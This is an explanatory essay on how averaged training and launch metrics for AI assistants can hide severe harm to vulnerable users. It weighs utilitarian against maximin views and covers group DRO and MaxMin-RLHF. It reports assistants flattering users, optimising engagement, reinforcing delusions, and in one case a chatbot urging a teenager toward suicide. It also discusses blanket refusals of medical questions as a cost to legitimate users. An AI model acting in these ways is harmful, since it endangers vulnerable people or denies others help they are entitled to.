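# Average wellbeing gains and severe harms to vulnerable users in AI assistants

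## How an average score can hide severe harm

The companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train them on judgments of how good their answers are, then decide whether to release a new version by comparing its scores with the old version's. Nearly all of these scores are averages over many people, so they can rise while a few people come to serious harm. A bad answer is dangerous for some users because they are suicidal, are losing touch with reality, or have nobody else to talk to. How developers should train assistants given this risk is an open question with at least five competing answers.

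### How a company trains an assistant

An assistant starts as a large language model that a company has trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This pre-trained model contains a great deal of knowledge but is hard to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a book on the methods that come next, gives an example from the pre-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

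Developers turn such a model into an assistant in three steps. They first train it to imitate examples of good answers. Next, people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model gives each response a single number, which is higher for responses that people would probably prefer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. Training InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, took about 10,000 examples, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

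Companies now go through many more rounds and combine several signals. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it rates responses on correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them, and that the relative weight given to each shapes the resulting model. Some of these signals come from paid annotators. Others are user feedback, such as a thumbs up, an emoji reaction or continuing the chat.

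### Three places where averaging happens

Averaging enters first when developers fit the reward model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The standard method assumes that a person prefers response $a$ to response $b$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,a)-r(x,b))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, so that a bigger gap in score means a more predictable choice. Training then looks for the scores that minimize the average error over all $N$ comparisons, with $y^{+}$ for the response the person chose and $y^{-}$ for the one they rejected:

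$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{+})-r(x_i,y_i^{-})\big)$$

Every comparison carries the same weight, so if one in a thousand comes from somebody in a crisis, that person's judgment makes up a thousandth of the data. A comparison also records which response someone preferred but not by how much.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to leave it out. Suppose that 80% of students are well off and gain 1 point each from the omission, while the other 20% lose 20 points each. The average student is 3.2 points worse off. But 80% of the votes favor the omission, so the fitted reward model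 scores it higher than mentioning the grant by $\ln(0.8/0.2)\approx1.4$, whether the poorer students lose 20 points each or 200.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when a reward model pools the choices of different people without knowing who they are, it ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is the average probability that a response wins against the alternatives. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls one likely result "minority erasure". Siththaranjan and colleagues concede that counting how strongly people feel is also risky, because a system that caters to whoever has the most extreme preferences could go badly wrong.

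The second average is the goal of reinforcement learning. In the vocabulary of that field an assistant is a policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability in each context. Training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The objective is the average score of the policy's responses, with prompts drawn as often as they occur in the training set $D$ and responses as often as the policy gives them. (Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.) A policy that gains 0.1 on each of 999 prompts and loses 50 on the thousandth still raises the average. This need not hurt anyone if the policy can tell the prompts apart, since the best average then comes from giving the best response in every context. But when a person in danger and a person who is fine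 type the same words, raising the average can mean harming the person in danger. And in the standard set-up, as Lambert describes it, an episode is one prompt and one response, so the average leaves out damage that builds up over forty conversations.

The third average is the one companies use to decide whether to launch a new version. In an A/B test, a company gives the new version to a random group of users, leaves another group on the old one and compares the two. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users and judges the results by "aggregate metrics": thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. According to *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends and fictional characters, published an early and unusually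 open account of its tests. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model to predict such things as whether the user would send another message. They first compared mean conversation length over about twelve hours, then followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days to see how many returned. Conversations grew by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%, but both measures would have counted a lonely person who could not stop chatting as a success.

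### Wellbeing rewards and vulnerable users

One response is to measure something better than approval. A wellbeing reward is a training signal meant to measure how much one or more conversations improve a user's life. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should offer at least one mode optimized for long-term wellbeing, meaning a person's functioning and life outcomes over weeks or longer. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each soothing answer is harmless by itself, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation.

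They list three signals that could measure this, in order of increasing cost. Developers could score single responses for behavior that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to take another person's perspective. They could train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. Or they could follow up with users over time and favor the conversations that led to less regret. Such a reward would correct what each person's score measures, but it wouldn't settle how to combine different people's scores. If a developer simply averages them, the result can still hide severe harm to some users.

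Tail harm is severe harm that falls on a small share of users or conversations. It falls mostly on vulnerable users, people who are more likely than most to be harmed by a given response, whether they are vulnerable for one night or for life. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority uses a similar idea in its *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021), which treats vulnerability as a spectrum on which anyone can move at any time. By its broad definition, 53% of adults showed at least one characteristic of vulnerability in October 2020. Most of them will not be harmed, so calling someone vulnerable means only that they are at higher risk.

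An answer that is safe for one reader can be dangerous for another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers to health and money questions from three leading assistants and had another AI model rate their safety from 1 to 7. Without information about the user, the answers scored about 5 ("safe"). When the researchers also gave that model a profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone who was poor, ill and isolated, the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). They did not check the model's ratings against those of human experts, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

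Four kinds of vulnerable user matter most for assistants. Users in crisis are in acute danger, most often of suicide, and the danger may pass within days. Users with delusions hold false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence, and they may be delighted with a conversation that reinforces those beliefs. Isolated users have few people to turn to. Heavy users use assistants far more than the typical user does.

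The groups overlap. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) has separate categories for psychosis and mania, for suicide and self-harm, and for emotional reliance on the assistant, but notes that some users show signs of more than one. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) describes a 30-year-old with no psychiatric history who developed grandiose delusions and at one point sent over 1,400 messages in 48 hours. It also describes a teenager with schizophrenia who had turned to chatbots for company, attempted suicide after a bot urged them to during a crisis, and went to hospital.

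Still, these groups are different, and heavy use in particular is a poor proxy for the others. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers over the conversations of about 6,000 very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most almost never showed the emotional signs the classifiers looked for. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. In the same project's 28-day trial with 981 participants, those who used ChatGPT longest ended up more dependent on it and socialized less. But participants chose how long to use it, so heavy use could be either a cause or a result of these problems.

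Lonely people who turn to AI companions may feel better for a while, but continued use can deepen the disconnection that led them there, according to earlier research reviewed in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026). In the experiment reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), giving up AI made participants less lonely. The effect did not depend on how many hours a day they had used it, but it was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. A cap on daily hours would restrict many contented programmers and miss an infrequent user who writes about suicide.

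### One update, a million users

Suppose a company has a perfect wellbeing measure, on a scale from 0 to 10, and a million users. An update raises wellbeing by 0.2 points for 999,000 of them and lowers it by 8 points for the other 1,000. A fall of 8 points takes someone from a good life to a desperate one. The change in the mean is

$$\frac{999{,}000\times0.2-1{,}000\times8}{1{,}000{,}000}\approx0.19$$

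and the update looks like a clear improvement. If nobody had come to harm, the figure would have been 0.20. With 1,000 people on the losing side, no loss that fits on the scale could turn the result around, because each of them would have to drop by about 200 points. At 8 points each, the mean would start to fall only once the update harmed more than about 24,000 people.

Real companies have no perfect measure, and they test on far fewer people. Take a rarer harm, one that strikes 1 user in 10,000, and a test that gives the update to 10,000 users. The chance that the test contains no case at all is

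$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx0.37$$

or 37%. It contains exactly one case about equally often. For a 95% chance of at least one, the company would need some 30,000 users.

A small increase in severe harm is hard to detect because any large group of users includes people who are already ill. By OpenAI's estimates, about 15 in 10,000 users would have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and about 7 would have conversations with possible signs of psychosis or mania, whichever version of the assistant they used. Chance alone moves a count of 15 up or down by about 4. A test would need roughly 2.4 million users in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 15 and 16 cases per 10,000 at the usual 5% significance level, even if the company identified every case correctly.

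An average gain is much easier to detect than a severe harm to one user. If wellbeing varies between users with a standard deviation of 2 points, a gain of 0.2 points in a test with 10,000 people in each arm is about seven times its standard error, which is strong evidence of a benefit. If one user loses 8 points, the mean for their arm falls by only 0.0008 points. Retention figures don't reveal the harm either, because a user who stops using the assistant because they are in hospital looks the same as one who got bored.

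Short tests can also hide harm. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) argues that experiments can miss a model's improvements when users need time to discover them. The paper is about benefits, but for much the same reason, a thirty-day test would miss a dependence that takes three months to form.

Companies know that average scores can miss rare events, and OpenAI also tests its models on difficult conversations chosen to provoke bad responses. These tests cover only the dangers someone anticipated. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that had done well in A/B tests. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, the habit of pleasing users at the expense of the truth or their own interests, and it withdrew the update within days.

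### Five views

There are five main proposals. The first is to keep maximizing the average, but with a measure that fully counts severe harm. The second is to train the assistant for the group that does worst. The third is to penalize the worst conversations, whoever has them. The fourth is to change whose feedback counts, so that the people who rate most often no longer determine how the assistant treats everyone. The fifth is to keep vulnerable users' conversations out of training, so that the assistant cannot learn from people in crisis how to keep them talking.

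The choice of training goal depends partly on values, especially on how many small gains can outweigh a ruined life, but much of it depends on facts. The case for changing the goal is weaker if assistants seldom cause the crises that show up in their conversations. If training on user feedback does teach assistants to exploit the people who are easiest to please, developers urgently need to decide whose feedback to count and whose conversations to train on. No new goal is needed if developers have already fixed most of the problem by other means, so it matters how today's assistants treat vulnerable users. Training for the worst-off users also requires identifying them, and many vulnerable users give no sign that they are vulnerable. Any form of protection may also make assistants less useful to other users, who may get blunter answers, needless warnings, or less help.

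## The case for maximizing average benefit

The simplest answer to tail harm is that a proper average already includes it. Slight improvements add a little to the total, while a ruined life subtracts everything that person lost. In the example of the million users, an update that harmed 1,000 people looked good because the scale counted a ruined life as only 40 times as important as a slight improvement. If the true ratio is above 999, the update lowers the average and the company should reject it. On this view, the company should correct the scale so that it measures harm at its full size. Abandoning the average could be worse, because a developer who looks only at the worst-off users might deny large benefits to millions of people to spare a few a slight loss.

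### Harsanyi's two arguments

The economist John Harsanyi gave the two best-known arguments for averaging. Both use "utility" in a technical sense, as a number that represents how a person would choose between gambles. If someone is indifferent between a guaranteed outcome and a coin toss between a better one and a worse one, the utility of the guaranteed outcome is halfway between the utilities of the other two.

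The first argument is a theorem from 1955, which Mongin (1994) ranks among the most fascinating results of early social choice theory. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its conditions. Each person's ranking of gambles must obey the axioms of expected utility theory, which are roughly rules of consistency. The overall ranking, which judges what is better for everyone taken together, must obey them too. Finally, a gamble that is at least as good for every person must be at least as good overall, and strictly better overall if it is better for somebody. Given these conditions, the overall value of an outcome $x$ has to be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

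$$W(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,u_i(x)$$

In a simple case, an assistant has two users, Ann and Ben. One version of the assistant leaves each of them at a utility of 5. With another version, a coin toss decides which of them ends up at 10 and which at 0. Ann and Ben each value the toss exactly as much as a sure 5, so the two versions must be equally good overall. If Ann and Ben count equally, it makes no difference which of them gets the 10, so the toss is exactly as good as either of its outcomes. An outcome of 10 and 0 is therefore as good as 5 and 5, and only total utility matters.

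*Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* points out that the theorem alone allows some people to count for more than others. Giving everyone equal weight requires a further assumption. With equal weights and a fixed number of users, maximizing the total also maximizes the average.

People who value equality for its own sake can reject the step from "equally good for each" to "equally good overall", since the coin toss is certain to leave one person with nothing. Another objection is that numbers derived from gambles may not measure wellbeing. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection". Greaves answers that "wellbeing" had no exact scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to supply one. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend Harsanyi differently in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*.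 They start from a utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk and prove that anyone who meets the theorem's conditions must judge by a weighted version of the same sum.

Harsanyi's second argument is about impartiality. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he asks what someone would choose if they did not know who they were going to be. Give that person the same chance, $1/n$, of taking each of the $n$ places in society, with the tastes of whoever holds it. Their expected utility is then

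$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i(x)$$

which is the average.

This test protects vulnerable users more than it may seem to. Behind the veil of ignorance, a person considering the update that harms 1 user in 1,000 faces a 99.9% chance of a slightly better assistant and a 0.1% chance of, say, a psychotic breakdown. Anyone who would turn that down considers the loss more than 999 times as large as the gain. If nearly everyone would turn it down, the update lowers average utility, and a developer who maximizes the average should not release it.

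### The attack on maximin

In 1975, Harsanyi criticized maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which the philosopher John Rawls had made the basis of a theory of justice. In Harsanyi's example, someone in New York can take a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but would have to fly to get to the Chicago job. The worst result of staying is a poor job, and the worst result of going is death in a plane crash, so maximin forbids the trip, however safe the plane and however good the job. Harsanyi adds that, by the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street.

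Maximin gives absolute priority to whoever in a society is worst off. Harsanyi imagines a doctor with two pneumonia patients and enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy and would recover fully. The other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under maximin, the doctor must treat the cancer patient, who is worse off. To maximize average benefit, the doctor would treat the otherwise healthy patient, who would gain more. Rawls replied that maximin was meant for a society's institutions, not for small cases like this one. Harsanyi pointed out that a health service has to make the same choice for hundreds of thousands of patients.

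The equivalent for an AI assistant would be to refuse all questions about medicine doses because a few users might misuse the answers. Parents, nurses and people with chronic illnesses would lose valuable information, and under a strict maximin rule their loss would not count if the worst-off users gained at all.

Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree because they hold different moral ideals, and that neither made an error in decision theory. Harsanyi also conceded that his rule and Rawls's maximin rule agree in most situations, and that maximin can be a useful approximation in fields such as taxation because it requires less detailed comparison of different people's utilities. AI developers can hardly make such comparisons at all, so this concession gives them some reason to consider maximin.

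### Many people at low risk

Public health offers a practical reason to look at everyone. In the 1980s, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose observed that many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few at high risk. In the data he used, mothers aged 40 or over had by far the highest risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, but they had only 13% of the affected babies. Mothers under 30 had about half of the affected babies, even though their risk was less than 1 in 1,000, because they had most of the babies overall.

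The same could hold for assistants. Suppose a company identifies 10,000 of its million users as high-risk, and 1 in 200 of them comes to serious harm, compared with 1 in 10,000 of the other 990,000. That makes 50 cases in the high-risk group and 99 outside it. Even if special treatment for the high-risk group worked perfectly, it would prevent only a third of the cases. Making the assistant a little less sycophantic with everyone might prevent more.

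Such measures bring a large benefit to the population but offer little to each person in it, a drawback Rose called the prevention paradox. A small risk can easily outweigh so small a benefit. In a World Health Organization trial, a cholesterol-lowering drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, although fatal complications occurred in only about 1 in 1,000 patients each year. Rose concluded that anyone who adds something new to people's lives for their own good must have adequate evidence that it is safe, whereas removing a harmful exposure needs less proof. An AI assistant is something new, so the argument for treating the whole population also puts the burden of proving safety on the companies.

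### Trials of benefit

The case for maximizing average benefit is strongest if assistants do a lot of good. The most favorable evidence comes from Therabot, a purpose-built therapy chatbot. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either four weeks with Therabot or a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores among the depressed participants had fallen by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. The effect on depression was about 0.85 to 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for any psychological treatment. The effects on anxiety and eating problems were somewhat smaller.

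But the trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*, excludes people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis. Staff also monitored the conversations, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns and correcting 13 of the chatbot's replies. No company could give that much attention to hundreds of millions of users. People on a waiting list also know they are getting nothing, so some of the difference may come from attention and hope. Heinz and colleagues call for a comparison with an active alternative.

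*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, after a chat with either the AI or a person. It did not change significantly after YouTube, and it rose by 5 points among those who did nothing. The groups were small, with only 54 people talking to the AI. In a longer experiment, 314 people completed a week of daily chats with a companion and felt less lonely after each session. The paper calls these reductions "momentary", which is compatible with the deactivation experiment described earlier, in which giving up AI made people less lonely.

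These participants were online survey workers, and the researchers screened them for understanding the questions and following instructions. People who found the daily chats unpleasant could leave, and 23% of the companion group dropped out during the week, compared with 14% of those who only reported how lonely they felt. Results may also differ between people who use the same product. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism, the size of a person's social network and problematic use were better predictors.

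The largest and least encouraging of these trials is *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of the first group reported having followed its advice. But their wellbeing was no better than the control group's, and it had been slightly worse straight after the conversation. Both groups had returned roughly to where they started. Similarly, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that people preferred the AI's advice even though neither AI nor human advice changed their behavior in tasks with incentives.

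Luettgau and colleagues also found that about 6–8% of participants in every group had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at follow-up, and that the rates did not differ by type of conversation. This is some reassurance about common harms, but only about 240 people in the control group returned for the follow-up, so the trial could reliably have detected a rise from 7% to about 12% but not a harm that affects 1 user in 1,000. Because everyone talked to the chatbot, the trial also could not show whether talking to it was better or worse than not doing so.

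The researchers deliberately avoided crisis use. They sampled the general population, limited each person to one conversation and ran a filter that replaced harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without the filter, 22 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. The trials therefore measure average effects mostly for people unlikely to suffer the worst outcomes, or under protections that ordinary users do not have. They also leave out much of what people use assistants for, such as writing, programming and looking things up, where there may be large benefits that loneliness scores would not measure.

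### How bounded ratings clip harm

A company that accepts all of Harsanyi's argument must still add up utilities, but it has ratings instead. A thumbs-down scores −1 whether the assistant got a recipe wrong or encouraged a suicide. Statisticians would call such a score clipped, because everything below the lowest value is recorded as the lowest value.

Suppose two versions of an assistant each have a million conversations. Version A gives 500 wrong recipes and does no severe harm. Version B gives 400 wrong recipes and severely harms 10 people. Assume everyone who gets a wrong recipe presses thumbs-down, and a severe harm is really 10,000 times as bad as a wrong recipe.

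| Per million conversations | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recipes | 500 | 400 |
| Severe harms | 0 | 10 |
| Score if each failure counts −1 | −500 | −410 |
| Score if the harmed users press thumbs-up | −500 | −390 |
| Score if each severe harm counts −10,000 | −500 | −100,400 |

B gets better ratings than A, and its lead grows if the harmed users are pleased with their conversations, as people with delusions may be. When the harm is counted at full size, B is about 200 times worse than A. Collecting more ratings does not reduce this error, because clipping is a bias, not noise. A developer who relies on clipped scores will accept one additional severe harm in return for preventing two wrong recipes, though at the assumed severity the trade should require preventing more than 10,000.

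Star ratings and surveys have the same defect in a milder form. Luettgau and colleagues measured depression with a two-question form that runs from 0 to 6, which cannot record further decline in the people who are worst off because they already score 6. The comparisons used to train reward models leave out the size of a harm altogether.

### Weighting harms by severity

The natural reply is to weight each harm by its severity. Health economists have done this for decades. In their usual unit, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year in full health counts as 1 and death as 0. One way to value a year with an illness is to ask people the highest risk of death they would accept for a cure. If someone would accept a 20% risk, a year with the illness counts as 0.8. Harsanyi defended the same approach, arguing that the risks people will take for something show how much it matters to them.

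The resulting weights differ enormously. Suppose a failed dinner makes one hour 10% worse, and a young adult's suicide takes away 50 years of healthy life. Fifty years is about 438,000 hours, so one suicide weighs as much as about 4.4 million failed dinners, a far larger ratio than a five-star scale can express.

Applying these weights to actual conversations requires judging how bad each answer is, and experts disagree about that. Luettgau and colleagues asked licensed professionals to grade AI advice from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (severely harmful). Agreement between graders ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team dropped the least consistent graders and the most disputed answers, then trained a model on the rest. The model picked the right one of the five levels 70% of the time, and was right 96% of the time when separating clearly safe answers from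 clearly harmful ones. So a model can learn to recognize plainly bad advice, but it is much less reliable at grading severity.

Large weights also magnify mistakes. If a detector catches all 10 severe harms in a million conversations and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 harmless ones, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms, so 99% of the penalty will fall on conversations in which nothing went wrong. Training on this signal would mostly teach the assistant to avoid whatever sets off the detector, which might be any mention of sadness. Harms that happen after the conversation ends and that nobody reports get no weight.

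It is also unclear whose preferences should set the weights. Harsanyi insists on judging each person's situation by that person's own tastes, so whether a diet rich in fish is good for a group of students depends on whether they like fish. But a person in a suicidal crisis may want to die tonight and be grateful next month to have survived, and someone with a delusion may value the conversations that reinforce it. A developer who overrides these preferences needs another standard of what is good for people, which the theorem does not supply. Measuring benefit in QALYs also gives less value to saving someone who is chronically ill or has few years left. The doctor's choice between the two pneumonia patients raises the same problem, and here the patient who loses out resembles many vulnerable users.

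Even if every benefit and harm were weighted correctly, maximizing the average would raise a moral question. With the figures above, it would justify an update that caused one additional suicide but spared slightly more than 4.4 million people a failed dinner. Defenders of the average can answer that everyone accepts such trades, since people drive to restaurants knowing that some drivers will die on the way. But a driver takes that risk for their own dinner, whereas an assistant mostly harms people who were already vulnerable, and the benefits go mostly to others.

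## The case for training on the worst-off group

If an assistant deepens one person's delusion, that person gains nothing from the help it gave a million others with their email. On the second view, a company should therefore judge an assistant that everyone uses by its results for the people it serves worst. To train this way, the company sorts users into groups, measures how well the assistant does for each group, and works to improve the lowest result.

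### Maximin and the priority view

The philosophical model is Rawls's maximin rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls thinks people behind the veil of ignorance should choose as if an enemy would assign them their place in society.

Rawls agreed with Harsanyi that maximin is usually a bad rule. If one lottery pays either nothing or $100 and another pays either one cent or $1, maximin picks the second, which is foolish unless the player needs that cent to stay alive. Rawls gave three conditions for using the rule: the chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities, the safe option is good enough that gains beyond it matter comparatively little, and the alternatives could lead to outcomes that nobody could accept. He later said that the first condition played only a minor part.

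These conditions fit some decisions about assistants better than others. A slightly less flattering assistant is still a good one, and a psychotic breakdown is an unacceptable outcome, so maximin is a plausible guide to how much an assistant should flatter people. It is a poor guide to handling questions about medicine doses, because refusing to answer them is not an acceptable safe option.

Prioritarianism is a milder view. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it, but it doesn't give the worst-off person absolute priority. One way to write it is

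$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(u_i)$$

where $u_i$ is the wellbeing of person $i$ and $f$ is a function that rises more and more slowly. If $f$ is the square root, raising someone from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 and raising someone from 8 to 9 adds 0.17, so the first improvement counts about 2.4 times as much. A prioritarian would rather see Ann and Ben at 5 each than at 10 and 0. Enough small gains can still outweigh a severe loss, but it takes more of them than under a plain average.

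### How group DRO works

Suppose a company has divided its users into $m$ groups. Write $D_g$ for the prompts of group $g$ and $r_g$ for the reward that measures how good a response is for that group. The worst-group objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_g,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]$$

The worst-group objective does not depend on group size. If a group of 50 users is doing worst, it alone determines the result, even if another group has 50 million users.

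The best-known algorithm for this kind of problem is group DRO, from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, who worked on models that classify photographs and sentences. DRO stands for distributionally robust optimization, which means training for the least favorable reweighting of the data within a stated set. In group DRO, the set contains every possible mixture of the groups. The algorithm lowers a loss, which measures how wrong the model is, instead of raising a reward:

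$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{g=1}^{m}q_g L_g(\theta)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L_g$ for its average loss on group $g$. The weights $q_g$ cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The weighted sum of the losses is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss, so the least favorable mixture consists of the worst-off group alone.

Jumping straight to that group at every step can make training unstable, so group DRO moves the weights gradually. Each step begins with a training example from some group $g$. The algorithm multiplies the group's weight by an amount that grows exponentially with the loss $\ell$ on that example,

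$$q_g\leftarrow q_g\,e^{\eta \ell}$$

where the step size $\eta$ controls how fast the weights move. It then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. Finally it adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the example, with a correction proportional to the group's new weight.

Take a group with 2% of the data and a loss of 1.2, while the other 98% has a loss of 0.2. The average loss is 0.22, which hides the problem almost completely. Start the weights at 2% and 98%, set the step size to 1, and suppose that the losses stay fixed and every round updates both groups. Each round multiplies the ratio of the small group's weight to the large group's by $e^{1.2-0.2}\approx2.72$. The small group's share rises to 5%, 13%, 29% and, after the fourth update,

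$$\frac{0.02\,e^{4\times1.2}}{0.02\,e^{4\times1.2}+0.98\,e^{4\times0.2}}\approx0.53$$

or 53%. In real training the losses would change too. As the model improved on the small group, that group's loss would fall, and the weights would stop moving once the two losses were equal.

### Memorization

This procedure can fail to help at all in large models. Sagawa and colleagues trained models to tell blond from dark hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, of which only 1,387 showed blond men. Ordinary training gave 94.8% accuracy on new photographs overall but 41.1% on the worst group. Group DRO gave 94.7% and 41.1%. Both models had memorized the training photographs, so the loss was close to zero for every group, and reweighting the groups could not correct errors that appeared only on new photographs.

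The remedy was to prevent memorization, either by penalizing large parameters much more heavily than usual or by ending training early. With the heavy penalty, group DRO reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst group and 93.5% overall. Ordinary training with the same penalty reached only 37.8% on the worst group, because a model that cannot fit every example fails on the rare ones first. Reward models are also large networks and could probably memorize a few hundred comparisons from a small group of users just as easily.

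Even then, small groups did worse on new data than in training. In a second task, on images of birds, accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower on new data for the smallest group, which had 56 training images, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. This term is ten times as large for a group with 100 examples as for one with 10,000. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy on the birds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. When $C$ was too high, the small groups did better but the large ones did worse.

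A simpler method is to sample every group equally often from the start. It came close to group DRO on both sets of photographs. On a task that involved judging whether one sentence contradicts another, however, its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO. Equal sampling corrects for a group's size but not for how hard the group is to learn.

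### Applying it to human preferences

Two methods from 2024 brought this idea to language models. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) addressed the problem that a single reward model mostly learns what the majority likes. They derived a lower bound on such a model's error in representing a group's preferences. The bound rises as the group's share of the data falls and as its preferences become more distinctive. In one experiment where the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, the reward model correctly predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than chance.

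MaxMin-RLHF uses expectation-maximization to learn several reward models without data on who belongs to which group. It assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Then, in each round of reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and trains the assistant on that group's reward model.

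In a small test with GPT-2, an early language model, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on one reward model produced positive, long-winded reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. The larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing 60 users from two groups with opposed preferences. After four rounds, the procedure had assigned every user to the correct group. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

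| Dataset and group | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, groups equal | One reward model, A outnumbers B 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, group A | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| First, group B | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Second, group A | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| Second, group B | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Third, group A | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Third, group B | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

Group B gained 10 to 15 points over the lopsided training, and group A lost nothing. On the third dataset, the two groups' average rose from 50.5 to 56.7. But MaxMin-RLHF seems to have trained its reward models on equal numbers of users from each group, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Against that column, group B's gain is only 2 to 8 points. With 50 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

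*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) builds on direct preference optimization, which uses no reward model and trains the assistant itself to make the chosen response more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than before. The method adds the user's group to the prompt, computes the training loss separately for each group, and minimizes the largest one. It weights the groups by the same exponential rule as group DRO, with a correction so that groups with little data are not at a disadvantage.

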